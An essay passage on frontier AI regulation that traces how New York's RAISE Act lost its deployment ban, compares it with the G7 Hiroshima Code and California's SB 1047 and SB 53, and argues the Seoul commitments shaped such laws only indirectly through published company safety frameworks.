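In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The governor signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments replaced most of the text with wording based on California's law and removed the ban. They also cut the maximum fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to the figures in the table. Mondaq, a legal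 news service, reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no company has yet had to comply with its main duties.

The ban that New York gave up looks more like the Hiroshima Code than the Seoul commitments. In Action 1 of the Code, the G7 also wanted systems not to pose "unreasonable risks", and the Code's preamble contains a flat prohibition with no thresholds. If the ban had survived, a court would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant, instead of holding the company to a level of risk it had chosen for itself.

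### Influence or resemblance?

There is little evidence that the Seoul commitments directly influenced these rules, despite the similar wording. Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, say that company frameworks served as a foundation for the rules in all three places. They trace those frameworks to Anthropic's first policy, which predates Seoul, and do not mention the commitments in that account.

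Before companies signed the Seoul commitments, California legislators were already considering a bill that would have required written safety protocols and barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. SB 53 kept the written protocol but left out the ban.

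*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares each safety and security measure in the code's third draft with what leading companies had already published. The comparison can show that a measure has a precedent, but not where the drafters found it. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the working groups that wrote the safety and security chapter, knew the Seoul commitments and had welcomed them in 2024. But he would also have known Anthropic's policy and the British government's paper of October 2023, both of which already connected risk levels to a decision to pause.

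The Seoul commitments probably influenced the law indirectly. Several companies published a framework only when the Seoul deadline arrived, and twelve companies had one by the time the EU and California settled their rules. Legislators could then require frameworks without asking most large developers to do anything unfamiliar, and a company that had already published one could not easily argue that the requirement was impractical. This argument is strongest for publishing frameworks and weakest for halting development or deployment, a decision California and New York left to the companies.
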